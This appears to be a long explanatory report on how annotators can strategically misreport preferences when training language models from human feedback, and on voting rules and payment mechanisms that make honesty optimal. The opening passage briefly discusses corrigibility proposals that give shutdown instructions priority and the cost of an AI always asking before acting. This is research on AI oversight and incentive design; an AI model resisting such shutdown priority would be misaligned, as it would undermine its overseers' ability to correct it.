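Later proposals also build in deference. In their second paper, Benavoli and colleagues give shutdown instructions strict priority, so that no gain on the task can justify disobeying one. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) gives the AI several utilities instead of one, and proves that these guarantee deference in an adapted version of the partially observable game. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) modifies whatever goal the AI already has, on the grounds that the off-switch result applies only to an AI that is trying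 to maximise a human's utility, and that such an AI is hard to build.

An AI that must always ask is less useful when its model is right. In the file-deletion game it would earn 1 instead of 1.75. In the calendar example with probability 0.95 and a user who errs 20% of the time, always asking lowers the average payoff by 1.1. But if the AI's model is wrong and the user would certainly dislike the change, asking her reduces the average loss from 20 to 4. A designer who thinks there is more than about a 6% chance that the model is wrong in this way should make the AI ask, even though the AI calculates that going ahead is better.

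## What happens when several people give feedback and each wants the model to suit them?

In an assistance game the human and the AI share a goal, but annotators who disagree may each try to move the model toward their own preferences. Hao and Duan (2024), in *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, write that current practice averages people's feedback and largely ignores the possibility that they misreport. The equilibrium of the game that this averaging creates is easy to work out.

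### Two annotators and an average

Suppose two annotators help decide how blunt a chatbot should be when it criticises a user's work, on a scale from 0 (gentle) to 1 (blunt). Each has an ideal θ, which is her type. The two ideals are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and each annotator knows only her own. They report numbers r₁ and r₂ between 0 and 1, and the developer sets the chatbot's bluntness to the average, x = (r₁ + r₂)/2. Each annotator's loss is (x − θ)², the squared distance from her ideal.

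An annotator whose ideal is 0.7 expects an honest colleague to report 0.5 on average. If she also reports honestly, the model will end up at 0.6 on average, which is too gentle for her. If she reports 0.9, it will end up at 0.7.

In general, she chooses r to minimise E[((r + r₂)/2 − θ)²]. The minimum is where the model's expected position equals her ideal, so her best reply is

r = 2θ − E[r₂].

If this number lies outside the scale, the nearest end of the scale is best. When both annotators follow the rule, each one's reports average 1/2 by symmetry, so the equilibrium strategy is

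r = 2θ − 1/2, cut off at 0 and 1.

Annotators with an ideal below 1/4 report 0 and those with an ideal above 3/4 report 1, so half of all reports are 0 or 1. This equilibrium is the only one, because if one annotator's reports average m, the other's best reply averages 3/4 − m/2, and both annotators can be giving best replies only if both averages are 1/2.

An annotator's expected loss has two parts. One comes from the gap between her ideal and where she expects the model to end up, and the other from the unpredictability of her colleague's report. When both annotators report honestly, each part is 1/48. In equilibrium both exaggerate, which halves the first part to 1/96 but doubles the second to 1/24. Their combined expected loss rises by 25%, from 1/12 to 5/48.

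The table gives each annotator's expected loss in units of 1/96, with annotator 1's loss first.

| | Annotator 2 is honest | Annotator 2 exaggerates |
|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1 is honest | 4, 4 | 6, 3 |
| Annotator 1 exaggerates | 3, 6 | 5, 5 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Exaggerating lowers an annotator's own loss by 1 and raises the other annotator's by 2, whatever the other does. Both therefore exaggerate, and both end up worse off than if they had been honest.

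Exaggeration can do harm even when the annotators agree. If both want 0.6, each reports 0.7 to offset a colleague who, on average, would want something gentler, so the model ends up at 0.7.

The ends of the scale limit the loss from exaggeration. If the developer accepted reports from −0.5 to 1.5, everyone could exaggerate as much as they wanted, and the total loss would be 1/6, twice the loss under honest reporting.

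With n annotators, each report moves the average by only 1/n of its size, so people exaggerate more. The equilibrium strategy becomes

r = 1/2 + n(θ − 1/2), again cut off at 0 and 1.

With ten annotators, only those with ideals between 0.45 and 0.55 report anything other than 0 or 1. Averaging therefore becomes close to a vote between the two extremes. Unlike in a majority vote, the minority still influences the result, because the model ends up close to the share of annotators who reported 1.

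Exaggeration raises the total loss above the honest total by a fraction (n − 1)/n², which is 25% for two annotators, 9% for ten and 1% for a hundred. In a large group with ideals spread evenly around the middle, exaggerations in opposite directions mostly cancel. They don't cancel if the group happens to lean one way. For example, ten annotators who all wanted 0.6 would all report 1, and the model would end up as blunt as possible. Such a group is very unlikely if the prior is correct.

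### When the annotators know each other's ideals

Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *The Battling Influencers Game*, computed equilibria for a similar contest, in which several "influencers" supply data to a system that combines their contributions in a sum with fixed weights. Each influencer knows what the others want, so these are ordinary Nash equilibria, not Bayesian ones. If no two influencers have the same target, then in every equilibrium where no one randomises, all but at most one exaggerate as much as they can. If one influencer doesn't, the system ends up exactly at that influencer's target.

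In one example, two influencers report on a scale from 0 to 6 and the system takes the average. If their targets are on opposite sides of the midpoint, they report 0 and 6 and the system ends up at 3. If the targets are 1 and 2, the first influencer reports 0, and the second reports 4 to bring the average to 2, even though his own target is below the midpoint.

When annotators' ideals are private information, their reports can be more moderate and the outcome still worse. For example, two chatbot annotators might have ideals of 0.6 and 0.61. If they know each other's ideals, they report 0.2 and 1, and the model ends up at 0.6, which suits both. If they know only the prior, they report 0.7 and 0.72, and the model ends up at 0.71, which is further from both ideals.

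But knowing each other's ideals doesn't lower the expected total loss, which is still 5/48 over all pairs of ideals. Annotators on the same side of the midpoint do better than they would with private information, while annotators on opposite sides do worse, because they always report the two extremes and leave the model at 1/2.

*Pure Nash Equilibria under the Affine Mechanism* (2026) studies a family of rules that includes the average, with both known and private types, and concludes that extreme exaggeration is inevitable.

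How far an annotator should exaggerate depends on her beliefs because she might overshoot. Wu and colleagues also consider influencers who can't overshoot because each wants the system to move as far as possible in one direction. Exaggerating as much as possible is then a dominant strategy, so nobody needs a prior. They also point out that even in the original game, influencers can reach an equilibrium without knowing each other's targets by taking turns adjusting to the others' latest reports.

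### Comparisons as votes

Annotators usually compare answers instead of giving them numerical scores. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that a Bradley-Terry reward model trained on everyone's comparisons ranks answers by their Borda count, a score from voting theory. An answer's Borda count is the share of people who prefer it to an alternative, averaged over all alternatives. The theorem assumes that data is unlimited, every pair of answers is compared equally often, and the reward model can assign any score to any answer.

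In the earlier example, 40% of users rank the three answers A, B, C; 30% rank them B, C, A; and 30% rank them C, A, B. A gets 70% of the votes against B and 40% against C, so its Borda count is 55%, compared with 50% for B and 45% for C. The model therefore gives A, which the users who like B best rank last.

That group can get its second choice, C, by changing a single label. If its members say they prefer C to B, C's share against B rises from 30% to 60%. C's Borda count is then 60%, and the model gives C.

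The other groups won't undo this, because those who like A best already vote against C in every comparison and those who like C best are getting what they want. If the three groups are the players and know each other's preferences, the lie is therefore part of a Nash equilibrium. Average utility falls from 0.55 to 0.45. Siththaranjan and colleagues take the incentive to misreport from a known result about the Borda count, which they credit to a 1998 work by Dummett, and don't derive an equilibrium themselves.

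Misreporting lowered welfare with averaging, but here it can raise welfare. In the earlier variant where the largest group hardly cares which answer it gets, the same lie raises average utility from 0.23 to 0.45.

Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a realistic case. A company trains a college-admissions chatbot on feedback from its customers, most of whom come from high-income families. These customers would rather not read about Pell Grants, a US aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention them less. This is slightly better for most users and much worse for the few who need the money. A low-income annotator could misreport her preferences by ranking information about grants above answers she found more useful, and this might make the chatbot better overall.

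Many annotators must tell such a lie for it to work. In the three-answer example, C overtakes A only if more than two thirds of the group that likes B best take part. One annotator in a large pool would almost never change the winner.

### One dishonest annotator among honest ones

Some newer methods estimate a separate reward function for each annotator, which preserves information about how strongly people feel. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) examines two of them. Pessimistic Social Welfare maximises a cautious estimate of the annotators' total reward. MaxMin-RLHF, the method of Chakraborty and colleagues described earlier, maximises the reward of the worst-off annotator. Each annotator's reward is a weighted sum of an answer's features, such as its length or tone, and only she knows her weights. A dishonest annotator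 labels as if her weights were different.

Small examples prove that neither method is strategyproof. Suppose annotator 1 values only detail and annotator 2 values only warmth. The first answer scores 1/2 on both, and the second scores 3/4 on detail and 0 on warmth. If both annotators label honestly, the first answer has a total reward of 1 and the second has 3/4, so Pessimistic Social Welfare selects the first, and annotator 1 gets 1/2.

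Now annotator 1 pretends to dislike warmth as much as she likes detail. The first answer appears to be worth nothing to her, so its total falls to 1/2 and the method chooses the second answer. Annotator 1 gains 1/4 and annotator 2 loses 1/2.

The same lie works against MaxMin-RLHF if annotator 2 gives equal weight to detail and warmth. The method protects whoever seems to be worst off, and annotator 1 makes sure that she seems worst off under the first answer. (If the method can randomise, it gives the second answer only 57% of the time, but the lie still pays.)

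#### How much damage can one person do?

Kleine Buening and colleagues also proved that a single strategic annotator can make the result of Pessimistic Social Welfare almost arbitrarily bad. Their construction uses a feature that nobody cares about. In the numerical version below, nobody can claim a total strength of preference above 1.

Ten annotators care only about accuracy, each with a weight of 0.1. The eleventh cares only about friendliness, with a weight of 1. The model can give one of two answers:

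| | Accuracy | Friendliness | Bullet points | True total reward | Total after the lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 0.99 | 0 | 0 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Answer B | 0 | 0.1 | 0.995 | 0.1 | 0.995 |

With honest labels, A wins easily. The eleventh annotator gets nothing from A and would prefer B, which is slightly friendly. She labels as if she cared only about bullet points, which makes B appear to be worth 0.995, and B wins. Stressing friendliness would not have worked, because B has so little of it and she already gives it the maximum weight. She gains 0.1, and the total reward falls by about 90%. The less friendly B is, the closer the loss gets to 100%, as long as she still prefers B.

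The lie works in this example only because the other annotators have weak preferences. The weights all ten of them put on accuracy add up to only the maximum weight one person may report. If each of them had a weight of 1, the lie would fail.

The result also depends on the other ten annotators being honest. When there are only two possible answers, exaggerating one's preference can never backfire, so it is a dominant strategy for everybody. In this example's equilibrium, all eleven annotators exaggerate as much as the method allows, which turns it into a majority vote, and the good answer, A, wins ten to one. The proposition therefore describes what one liar can do to ten honest people, not what happens in equilibrium. A majority vote is a problem when a minority cares much more than the majority, since everyone appears to care equally.

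Other ways of combining opinions give a single person even more power. Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, let annotators report probabilities instead of choices. One rule in the family they study takes the lowest probability that anyone assigns to each answer, then rescales these numbers to add up to 1. Suppose there are two answers, and one annotator gives the first a probability of 0.6 while all the others give it 0.2. If everyone reports honestly, the result for the first answer is 1/3. If she reports 13/15 instead, the result is exactly 0.6, however many people disagree with her.

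### Can annotators manipulate standard training by overstating how much they care?

Standard training doesn't estimate separate reward functions, so an annotator can't simply claim a larger weight. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, worked out when she can still do something similar. They assume that utilities are weighted sums of features and that the finished model faces the same mix of questions as in training. They also assume that the model chooses between two answers at random, with probabilities given by the Bradley-Terry formula, rather than always giving the higher-scoring one.

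Under these assumptions, standard training gives everyone the same expected utility as a lottery that follows a randomly chosen annotator's label on each question. If annotators always pick the answer they prefer, honesty is a dominant strategy, because an annotator's label matters only when the lottery selects it, and then it decides the answer.

A false label helped a group in the Borda count result, even though people chose without error, because the developer used the scores differently. The model there always gave the top-scoring answer, and the group changed which answer that was by falsely ranking C above B. If the model followed the lottery instead, the same lie would sometimes make it give C when it could have given B, and the group would gain nothing in return.

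Honest reporting stops being optimal when labels are noisy in the way the Bradley-Terry formula describes. An honest annotator who prefers one answer by 1 point would then pick it 73% of the time. If she supplies a tenth of the labels on that question and picks that answer every time instead, the model gives it 2.7 percentage points more often. Wojtowicz and colleagues proved that an annotator in this setting always benefits from overstating the strength of her preferences, whatever the others report. There is no best report, because exaggerating more always brings a little more influence.

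It is debatable whether this counts as lying. An annotator who always picks the answer she prefers is honest in the ordinary sense. She misreports only if her occasional choice of the other answer was meant to show how little she cared. If the noise comes from tiredness or carelessness, she may be unable to remove it, and the developer would presumably be glad if she did.

When annotators always pick their favourite answer, their labels no longer show how strongly they prefer it. Suppose one annotator prefers the first answer by 3 points, and two others prefer the second by half a point each. The first answer is better by 2 points in total. With noisy labels, the model gives the first answer 57% of the time. If all three annotators always pick their favourite, it does so only 33% of the time.

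The effect is small when people have clear preferences. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that the difference between noisy and error-free labelling shrinks exponentially as annotators become more decisive, because someone who already picks her favourite 99% of the time has little room to exaggerate.

### Do real annotators try to steer models?

Not all of these results predict what annotators will do. Some of them show only that a lie can pay in a particular case.

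| Result | What annotators know about the others | Kind of result |
|---|---|---|
| Exaggeration under averaging, private ideals | The prior | Bayesian Nash equilibrium |
| Wu and colleagues on influencers | Everyone's targets | Nash equilibrium |
| The false label in the three-answer example | Everyone's preferences | Nash equilibrium among groups |
| Kleine Buening and colleagues on existing methods | Everyone's labels | Worst-case examples, with one liar |
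| Wojtowicz and colleagues on noisy labels | Nothing is needed | Holds whatever the others report, but there is no equilibrium because no report is best |

We would need a prior over annotators' weights and the answers' features to turn the worst-case examples into predictions. We could then estimate how often an annotator who didn't know the others' labels would expect to gain by lying. The eleventh annotator in the bullet-point example takes a risk if other answers are possible, because her labels could lead the model to give an answer full of bullet points and with no friendliness.

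There is much more theory than evidence about how people giving feedback behave. Kleine Buening and colleagues write that labellers might misreport to promote views they favour, and Wu and colleagues write that data providers could have a motive to do so, but both groups argue from incentives, not observed cases. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026), a review of systems that learn how to combine people's preferences, lists robustness to strategic manipulation as an unsolved problem.

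There is better evidence that annotators have something to gain from misreporting. Wojtowicz and colleagues estimated the preferences of 2,387 people who had compared chatbot answers for a dataset called Community Alignment. They calculated that a model trained in the standard way would leave some of these people worse off than one that chose between answers at random. But they estimated these preferences by assuming that people chose honestly, so the study can't show whether anyone misreported.

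Other fields offer some indirect evidence. According to *Pure Nash Equilibria under the Affine Mechanism*, organisations that average people's judgements often adjust the average when the stakes are high. Figure skating, for example, uses a trimmed mean, which drops the most extreme scores. But skating judges may care a great deal about who wins, while a paid annotator may care mostly about her fee.

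She may also have too little influence to bother. In the averaging game with 1,000 annotators, exaggerating reduces her expected loss by only about 0.1%, so even a slight dislike of lying would keep her honest. Deliberate steering seems more likely in a small expert panel or in a group that coordinates its labels.

This misreporting would also be hard to detect. An annotator who wants 0.2 and reports 0 looks the same as one who really wants 0. To tell them apart, researchers would need another source of information about what the annotators want. For instance, they could ask the same people to judge two similar sets of answers, after telling them that their labels for one set will train a model and their labels for the other won't.

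## Can voting rules or payments make honest feedback an equilibrium?

Misreporting is hard to detect, so a developer may do better to choose a rule under which nobody gains from it. Mechanism design, the branch of economics that studies such rules, offers two main ways to do this: combining reports in a way that ignores exaggeration, or charging people for their influence.

### Why designers can concentrate on honest rules

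In the averaging game with two annotators, someone whose ideal bluntness is θ reports 2θ − 1/2, cut off at 0 and 1. Suppose the developer instead asks for their ideals and has software exaggerate for them, converting each stated ideal θ to 2θ − 1/2, applying the same cut-offs, and averaging the two results. An annotator who wants 0.7 would have reported 0.9 under the old rule, and the software now enters 0.9 for her if she tells the truth. Since 0.9 was already her best report, she can't do better by misstating her ideal.

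For any rule and any of its equilibria, the developer can build each person's equilibrium strategy into the rule, which makes honesty an equilibrium with the same outcomes. Economists call this the revelation principle. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Incentive Compatibility for AI Alignment in Sociotechnical Systems*, describe honesty as a "free lunch" for the developer, because requiring it rules out no outcome that another rule could reach in a Bayesian Nash equilibrium. The developer can therefore search only among rules under which honesty is an equilibrium. If none of them achieves some goal, no other rule can achieve it in equilibrium either.

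The principle doesn't improve the outcome. The two annotators still have an expected total loss of 5/48, compared with 1/12 if they had reported honestly under the original rule. The honest equilibrium may not be the only one. The principle also requires that people can state their whole type, which is easy when the type is one number but not when it is a person's entire taste in answers.

The rule with built-in exaggeration is Bayesian incentive compatible but not strategyproof. The software exaggerates by the right amount for someone who knows only that her colleague's ideal is equally likely to be anywhere on the scale. If both annotators want 0.6 and know it, honest reports put the model at 0.7. If one of them claimed to want 0.5 instead, the software would enter 0.5 for her and 0.7 for her colleague, and the model would end up at 0.6.

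Bayesian incentive compatibility requires the developer to know the prior and the annotators to share it. A strategyproof rule needs no prior, because honesty must be best even for an annotator who has seen everyone else's report. Far fewer rules meet that standard. By the revelation principle, if every annotator has a dominant strategy under some rule, even if that strategy is dishonest, then a strategyproof rule exists with the same outcomes.

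### Taking the median

Suppose three annotators want a bluntness of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.7, and the developer uses the median report instead of the average. If all three are honest, the model's bluntness is 0.6. The annotator who wants 0.7 can't raise it, because any report above 0.6 leaves the median unchanged and any report below 0.6 lowers it. Similarly, the annotator who wants 0.2 can't lower it, and the annotator who wants 0.6 already has her ideal.

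Each annotator in effect gets the point between the other two reports that is closest to her ideal. She can't move the ends of that interval, so reporting a different point can't help her and may hurt her. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that every strategyproof method in their model likewise gives each person her favourite option from a menu that depends only on the others' reports.

The argument requires single-peaked preferences, meaning that an annotator has one ideal point and likes the model less the further it moves from that point in either direction. The argument holds however quickly her satisfaction falls and whatever she believes about the other annotators. An annotator who likes very gentle and very blunt criticism but hates anything in between does not have single-peaked preferences and might gain by lying.

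Two reports have no middle one, but the developer can add a fixed vote of, say, 1/2 and take the median of the three numbers. Hervé Moulin studied such rules in a 1980 paper. If both annotators' ideals are on the same side of 1/2, the annotator closer to 1/2 gets her ideal. Otherwise the model is set to 1/2. The averaging game has the same outcomes when the annotators know each other's ideals, so the expected total loss is again 5/48.

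The median is more useful than the average when a group's preferences differ from what the prior suggests. If ten annotators all wanted 0.6, they would push an average to 1, but the median of their reports would be 0.6.

However, the median takes no account of how far the model is from the people on either side of it. If 51 annotators want 0.5 and 49 want 1, the median is 0.5 and the honest average is 0.745. The total squared loss is 12.25 at the median and 6.25 at the average. (If each person's loss were the distance itself and not its square, the median would minimise the total, and honesty would cost nothing.)

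### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

The median rule requires that the answers can be placed on a line so that everybody's preferences have a single peak. With three answers on such a line, nobody ranks the middle one last. The earlier three-answer example has no such line, because each answer is some group's last choice.

Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that if people may rank the answers in any order, the voting rule doesn't randomise, and at least three answers can win, then the only strategyproof rule is a dictatorship, which always picks one fixed person's favourite. If only two answers can win, a majority vote is strategyproof.

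Kleine Buening and colleagues used this theorem to show how much welfare a strategyproof training method can lose. They consider annotators who value their favourite answer at 1, their second choice at almost 1, and everything else at almost 0. In these cases, a method that turns labels into a single answer is a voting rule, so the theorem implies that a strategyproof method must either follow one annotator's ranking or choose between two fixed answers.

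Following one annotator and choosing between two fixed answers both do badly in the worst case. Suppose the first of five annotators values answer A at 1 and B at 0.99, while the other four value A at 0 and B at 1. A method that always picks the first annotator's favourite chooses A, for a total value of 1, although B would have given 4.99. If the method can only choose between two fixed answers, everybody's favourite may be a third one, and the total is then close to zero. In general, a strategyproof method with k annotators achieves at most about 1/k of the best possible welfare in the worst case. More labels don't help, because this limit applies even with perfect knowledge of the reported preferences.

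By the revelation principle, the same limit applies to any deterministic method that gives every annotator a dominant strategy, even if that strategy isn't honest reporting. It doesn't apply to methods that are only Bayesian incentive compatible.

Kleine Buening and colleagues extend the bound to methods that randomise, but they overlook some of these in their proof. For example, a developer could draw one annotator at random, discard a random half of the answers, and let her choose from the rest, which gives her no reason to lie. In the proof's test case, the annotators all have different favourites but share a second choice. This method picks that second choice about a quarter of the time, so it gets at least about a quarter of the best welfare however many annotators there are. It does much worse if each annotator has many near-favourites of her own, so the gap in the proof doesn't show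 the bound is wrong.

### Voting on each question separately

The theorem allows people to have any ranking, but real preferences may be more orderly. Wojtowicz and colleagues assume that a model faces many questions with two possible answers each, and that an annotator's total utility is the sum of her utilities from each question. The developer can then hold a separate vote on each question. An annotator's vote on one question doesn't affect the others, so voting against her preference can only hurt her. Every method of this kind is strategyproof as long as an extra vote for an answer never makes the model less likely to give it.

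These votes ignore how much people care. One rule in this family picks a random person and follows her preferences. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that this rule can achieve an arbitrarily small share of the best possible welfare. In the worst case, a small group cares intensely about something and a large majority weakly wants the opposite.

They also estimated the loss on real choices about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot answers. The loss was limited in all four datasets because none contained such a sharp conflict. For kidneys and food donations, people mostly agreed on what was better and disagreed on how much it mattered. The estimates may miss intense preferences that their limited set of features doesn't describe.

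### The Pessimistic Median of MLEs

Kleine Buening and colleagues propose a method that works from ordinary comparisons. An MLE, or maximum likelihood estimate, is the set of weights that makes a person's labels most probable. As before, each annotator's reward is a weighted sum of an answer's features. The method has five steps:

1. Estimate each annotator's weights separately from her own comparisons.
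2. Surround each estimate with a confidence set, which contains all the weights that fit her labels nearly as well.
3. For every combination of weights from these sets, take the median across annotators for each feature. This produces a set of possible median weights.
4. Give each policy the lowest reward it would earn under any of those medians.
5. Choose the policy whose lowest reward is highest.

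The pessimism in the fourth step keeps the method from choosing a policy that looks good only because the labels contain little information about it.

In the earlier example, one annotator overruled ten others who wanted accuracy by claiming to care only about bullet points. Here her lie would have no effect, because the other ten put no weight on bullet points and the median weight would stay at zero.

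#### Why the features must be independent

The guarantee requires that the model be able to set each feature anywhere in its range, whatever it does with the others. The achievable combinations of features then form a hyperrectangle, a box with any number of dimensions. The best policy pushes every feature with a positive median weight to its maximum and every feature with a negative one to its minimum. Only the sign of the median matters, so a majority vote decides each feature, and exaggerating a weight doesn't change anyone's vote.

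Without the box, exaggeration can work. Suppose the model can give only two answers. The first scores 1/2 on both detail and warmth, and the second scores 3/4 on detail and 0 on warmth.

| | Weight on detail | Weight on warmth |
|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Annotator 2 | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| Annotator 3 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Median | 1 | 0.6 |

With the median weights, the first answer is worth 0.8 and the second 0.75, so the model gives the first. Annotator 1 prefers the second, which is worth 0.75 to her, while the first is worth 0.6. If she claims a weight of 2 on detail, the median for detail rises to 1.5. With these weights, the second answer scores 1.125 and the first 1.05, so the model gives the second. Features of real answers often depend on each other in this way. For example, a model can't add detail without adding length.

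#### How much can an annotator gain, and how much welfare is lost?

Even with the box, the method is only approximately strategyproof, because it has to estimate weights from noisy labels. An annotator who slightly likes humour may by chance produce labels that suggest she dislikes it. She can make this less likely by labelling as if she liked humour more. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, with high probability, her gain from misreporting is at most a constant times

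κ · √((d + log(k/δ)) / n),

where d is the number of features, n is the number of comparisons she labels, and δ is the probability that the bound fails. The factor κ is larger when her comparisons cover the model's possible behaviours less well. Four times as many comparisons roughly halve the bound.

The bound on the loss of average welfare has two parts. The first shrinks roughly as √(d/k) as the number of annotators, k, grows. The second grows as k · √(d/n), where n is the number of comparisons each annotator labels, so with ten times as many annotators, each would have to label about a hundred times as many comparisons to keep it constant. The bound holds if annotators use any dominant strategy, honest or not.

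The first part is too optimistic for some populations. Its proof uses a lemma that the median of many annotators' weights approaches their mean, which is true of symmetric distributions but not of skewed ones. Suppose 60% of annotators put a weight of −0.1 on humour and 40% put a weight of 1 on it. The median is −0.1, so the method removes humour even though its mean weight is 0.34. Recruiting more annotators from the same population won't change this.

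### Charging people for their influence

A vote doesn't show how strong a preference is. If the developer asks people how strongly they feel, those people have a reason to exaggerate unless they lose something by doing so. The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism chooses the outcome with the highest total reported value and charges each person the amount by which her participation reduces everyone else's total reported value.

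For example, three people are choosing between models X and Y. X is worth 10 more than Y to A, while Y is worth 4 more than X to each of B and C. If all three report honestly, X wins by 10 to 8. Without A, Y would have won and B and C would have been better off by a total of 8, so A pays 8 and gains 2 overall. B and C pay nothing, because removing either one would not change the result.

Now suppose B claims that Y is worth 7 to him. Y then wins by 11 to 10. Without B, X would have won by 10 to 4, so his participation reduces the other two's total value by 6. He therefore pays 6, although Y is worth only 4 to him.

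Stanford's *Aggregation*, a textbook chapter on combining people's preferences, gives the general formula. If bⱼ(ω) is the value that person j reports for outcome ω, and ω* is the chosen outcome, person i pays

pᵢ = max over ω of Σⱼ≠ᵢ bⱼ(ω) − Σⱼ≠ᵢ bⱼ(ω*).

Her own report doesn't affect the first term, so her true value for the outcome minus her payment equals the total of her true value and everyone else's reported values, plus a constant. If she reports honestly, the developer chooses the outcome that maximises this total, so honesty is a dominant strategy. The second-price auction is a special case. Without the winner, the second-highest bidder would get the painting, so the winner pays the second-highest bid.

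The Stanford chapter also lists weaknesses, and the example with X and Y shows how serious they are. If B and C agree to claim 10 each, Y wins by 20 to 10 and neither pays anything. Without B, for instance, X and Y would tie at 10, so the other two get a reported total of 10 whether or not he takes part. B can also do this without C by opening two accounts and claiming 10 from each, in which case Y wins and both accounts pay nothing.

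Sharing out A's payment of 8 can also give people a reason to lie. Suppose the developer splits it equally between B and C. B could then claim 5 instead of 4. X would still win, but A's payment would rise to 9 and B's share would rise from 4 to 4.50. To keep everyone honest, the developer can return money to a person only in amounts that her own report doesn't affect.

### Payments for fine-tuning

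*Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) applies these payments to a company that fine-tunes one language model for several groups, such as a firm's departments or a city's hospitals. Each group reports its size and a reward model. The company maximises the groups' total reward, weighted by size, minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model.

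Without payments, honest reporting is rarely a group's best strategy. If a group prefers some answers to others but still places some value on its least favourite, it can gain by understating that value, whatever the other groups report. For groups that value their least favourite answer at zero, a second theorem gives a condition under which honesty isn't optimal, and the proof shows that this condition is very likely to hold.

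In a small example, two groups of one person each must share a model that can give two answers and initially gives each half the time. Group 1 values the answers at 1 and 0.5, and group 2 values them at 0.5 and 1. With a Kullback-Leibler penalty weighted by λ = 0.5, honest reports leave the model at 50% for each answer. If group 1 falsely reports that the second answer is worth 0, the model gives the first answer 73% of the time.

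| Group 1's report | Value of the model to group 1 | Payment | Value minus payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest (1 and 0.5) | 0.75 | 0.06 | 0.69 |
| Exaggerated (1 and 0) | 0.87 | 0.23 | 0.63 |

The payment is the VCG payment, except that it counts the penalty for drift as well as the other groups' rewards. Sun and colleagues prove that this makes it a dominant strategy for a group to report both its reward model and its size honestly, and that an honest group never pays more than the trained model is worth to it. For the usual penalties, any other payment rule that makes honesty dominant differs from this one only by an amount that the group's own report can't affect.

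The result holds approximately if the company measures each reward to within ε, since a group of w people can then gain at most 2wε by lying about its reward model. But the method doesn't work for objectives that aren't sums, such as maximising the reward of the worst-off group.

Calculating the payments exactly takes a lot of computation, because the company has to train another model with each group left out. With ten groups, this means ten extra training runs. Sun and colleagues suggest using checkpoints saved during the main run instead, which requires no extra training but no longer strictly guarantees honesty. Alternatively, the company could stop the extra runs early. Honesty then remains a dominant strategy, but the company may end up paying some groups.

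They tested the payments on Llama-2 7B, a small language model. In one task, one group wanted harmless answers and the other wanted humour; in the other task, the groups wanted different qualities in summaries of Reddit posts. To save computation, they trained one model on each group's reward, blended the two in various proportions, and let the rule choose among the blends. A group could lie by overstating its size or exaggerating its disagreement with the other group. Either lie got the group a model it preferred, but raised its payment by more than it gained, so honest reporting was the best choice in every case.

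The theory already guarantees that honesty is the best strategy once the payments apply, so the more informative finding is that groups can gain from simple lies without them. Because the groups in these experiments were reward models, the results don't show whether people would understand the payments or respond to them.

Few people could hand over a reward model. In *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism*, Landolt, Maddux and colleagues (2025) instead estimate each person's costs from pairwise comparisons and use the estimates to calculate payments. With K comparisons per person, the most anyone can gain by lying shrinks roughly as 1/√K. An honest participant can also lose up to about that much, because the estimates may be wrong. They tested the method on a simulated electricity market where households are paid to shift their consumption, not on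 language models.

### Payments that stay within the group

In 1979 the economists Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet published a way to keep all the money among the participants. In their expected-externality mechanism, each person pays the average cost that her report imposes on the others, given the prior, instead of the actual cost. This payment depends only on her own report, so the developer can pass it on to the others without affecting their incentives.

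In the game with two annotators and an average, a report of r costs a colleague with a uniformly distributed ideal θ₂ an expected

E[((r + θ₂)/2 − θ₂)²] = (r − 1/2)²/4 + 1/48.

The 1/48 is the same for both annotators, so it cancels out. Each annotator then pays the other (r − 1/2)²/4, which increases as their report r moves further from 1/2.

An annotator who wants 0.7 used to report 0.9, which put the model's expected position at exactly 0.7. She now pays 0.04 for that report. If she reports 0.7 instead, she pays 0.01 and loses another 0.01 because the expected position is 0.6. Her total loss from reporting honestly is therefore 0.02, half her loss from exaggerating. In general, if the other annotator is honest and the prior is right, the best report is always r = θ.

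The table compares four rules for these two annotators, in units of 1/96 and with money measured on the same scale as the loss.

| Rule | Is honesty best? | Expected total loss from the model | Money leaving the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | No | 10 | 0 |
| Median with a fixed vote at 1/2 | Yes, whatever the other reports | 10 | 0 |
| Average with VCG payments | Yes, whatever the other reports | 8 | 8 |
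| Average with expected-externality payments | Yes, if the other is honest and the prior is right | 8 | 0 |

VCG payments lead to the best position for the model, but the annotators lose a total of 16 including their payments, which is more than they lose when both exaggerate. Expected-externality payments lead to the same position and keep the money between the two annotators.

However, the developer needs the right prior to set the payments. Suppose the ideals average 0.7 and the annotators know it, but the developer still charges for distance from 0.5. In the new equilibrium, each annotator reports 0.067 below her ideal, as long as the ends of the scale don't limit the reports. The mechanism also assumes that the annotators' types are independent, and in general it doesn't guarantee that everyone gains by taking part.

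### Could a developer charge the public?

Kleine Buening and colleagues designed their method without payments because they think payments are often impractical. Users who click a thumbs-down button are volunteering their feedback and are unlikely to agree to be charged for it. A company could more easily deduct charges from paid annotators' fees, or reward people with something other than money. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026), for instance, counts a rule as truthful if honest workers end up with more long-term influence or pay.

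The charges would also be tiny in a large group. If the reports of n annotators are averaged, the VCG payment of someone with ideal θ is about (θ − m)²/n, where m is the average of the other reports. As n grows, collecting the payment would soon cost more than the payment is worth. But the developer couldn't drop the charges, because without them annotators have reason to exaggerate even more in a large group than in a pair.

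A more basic objection is that payments weight people's preferences by willingness to pay, which depends on wealth. In the earlier college-admissions chatbot example, an auction for influence would favour wealthier families over the students who need to hear about Pell Grants. Honest reports would then lead to the outcome with the highest total willingness to pay, which may not be the one with the highest welfare.

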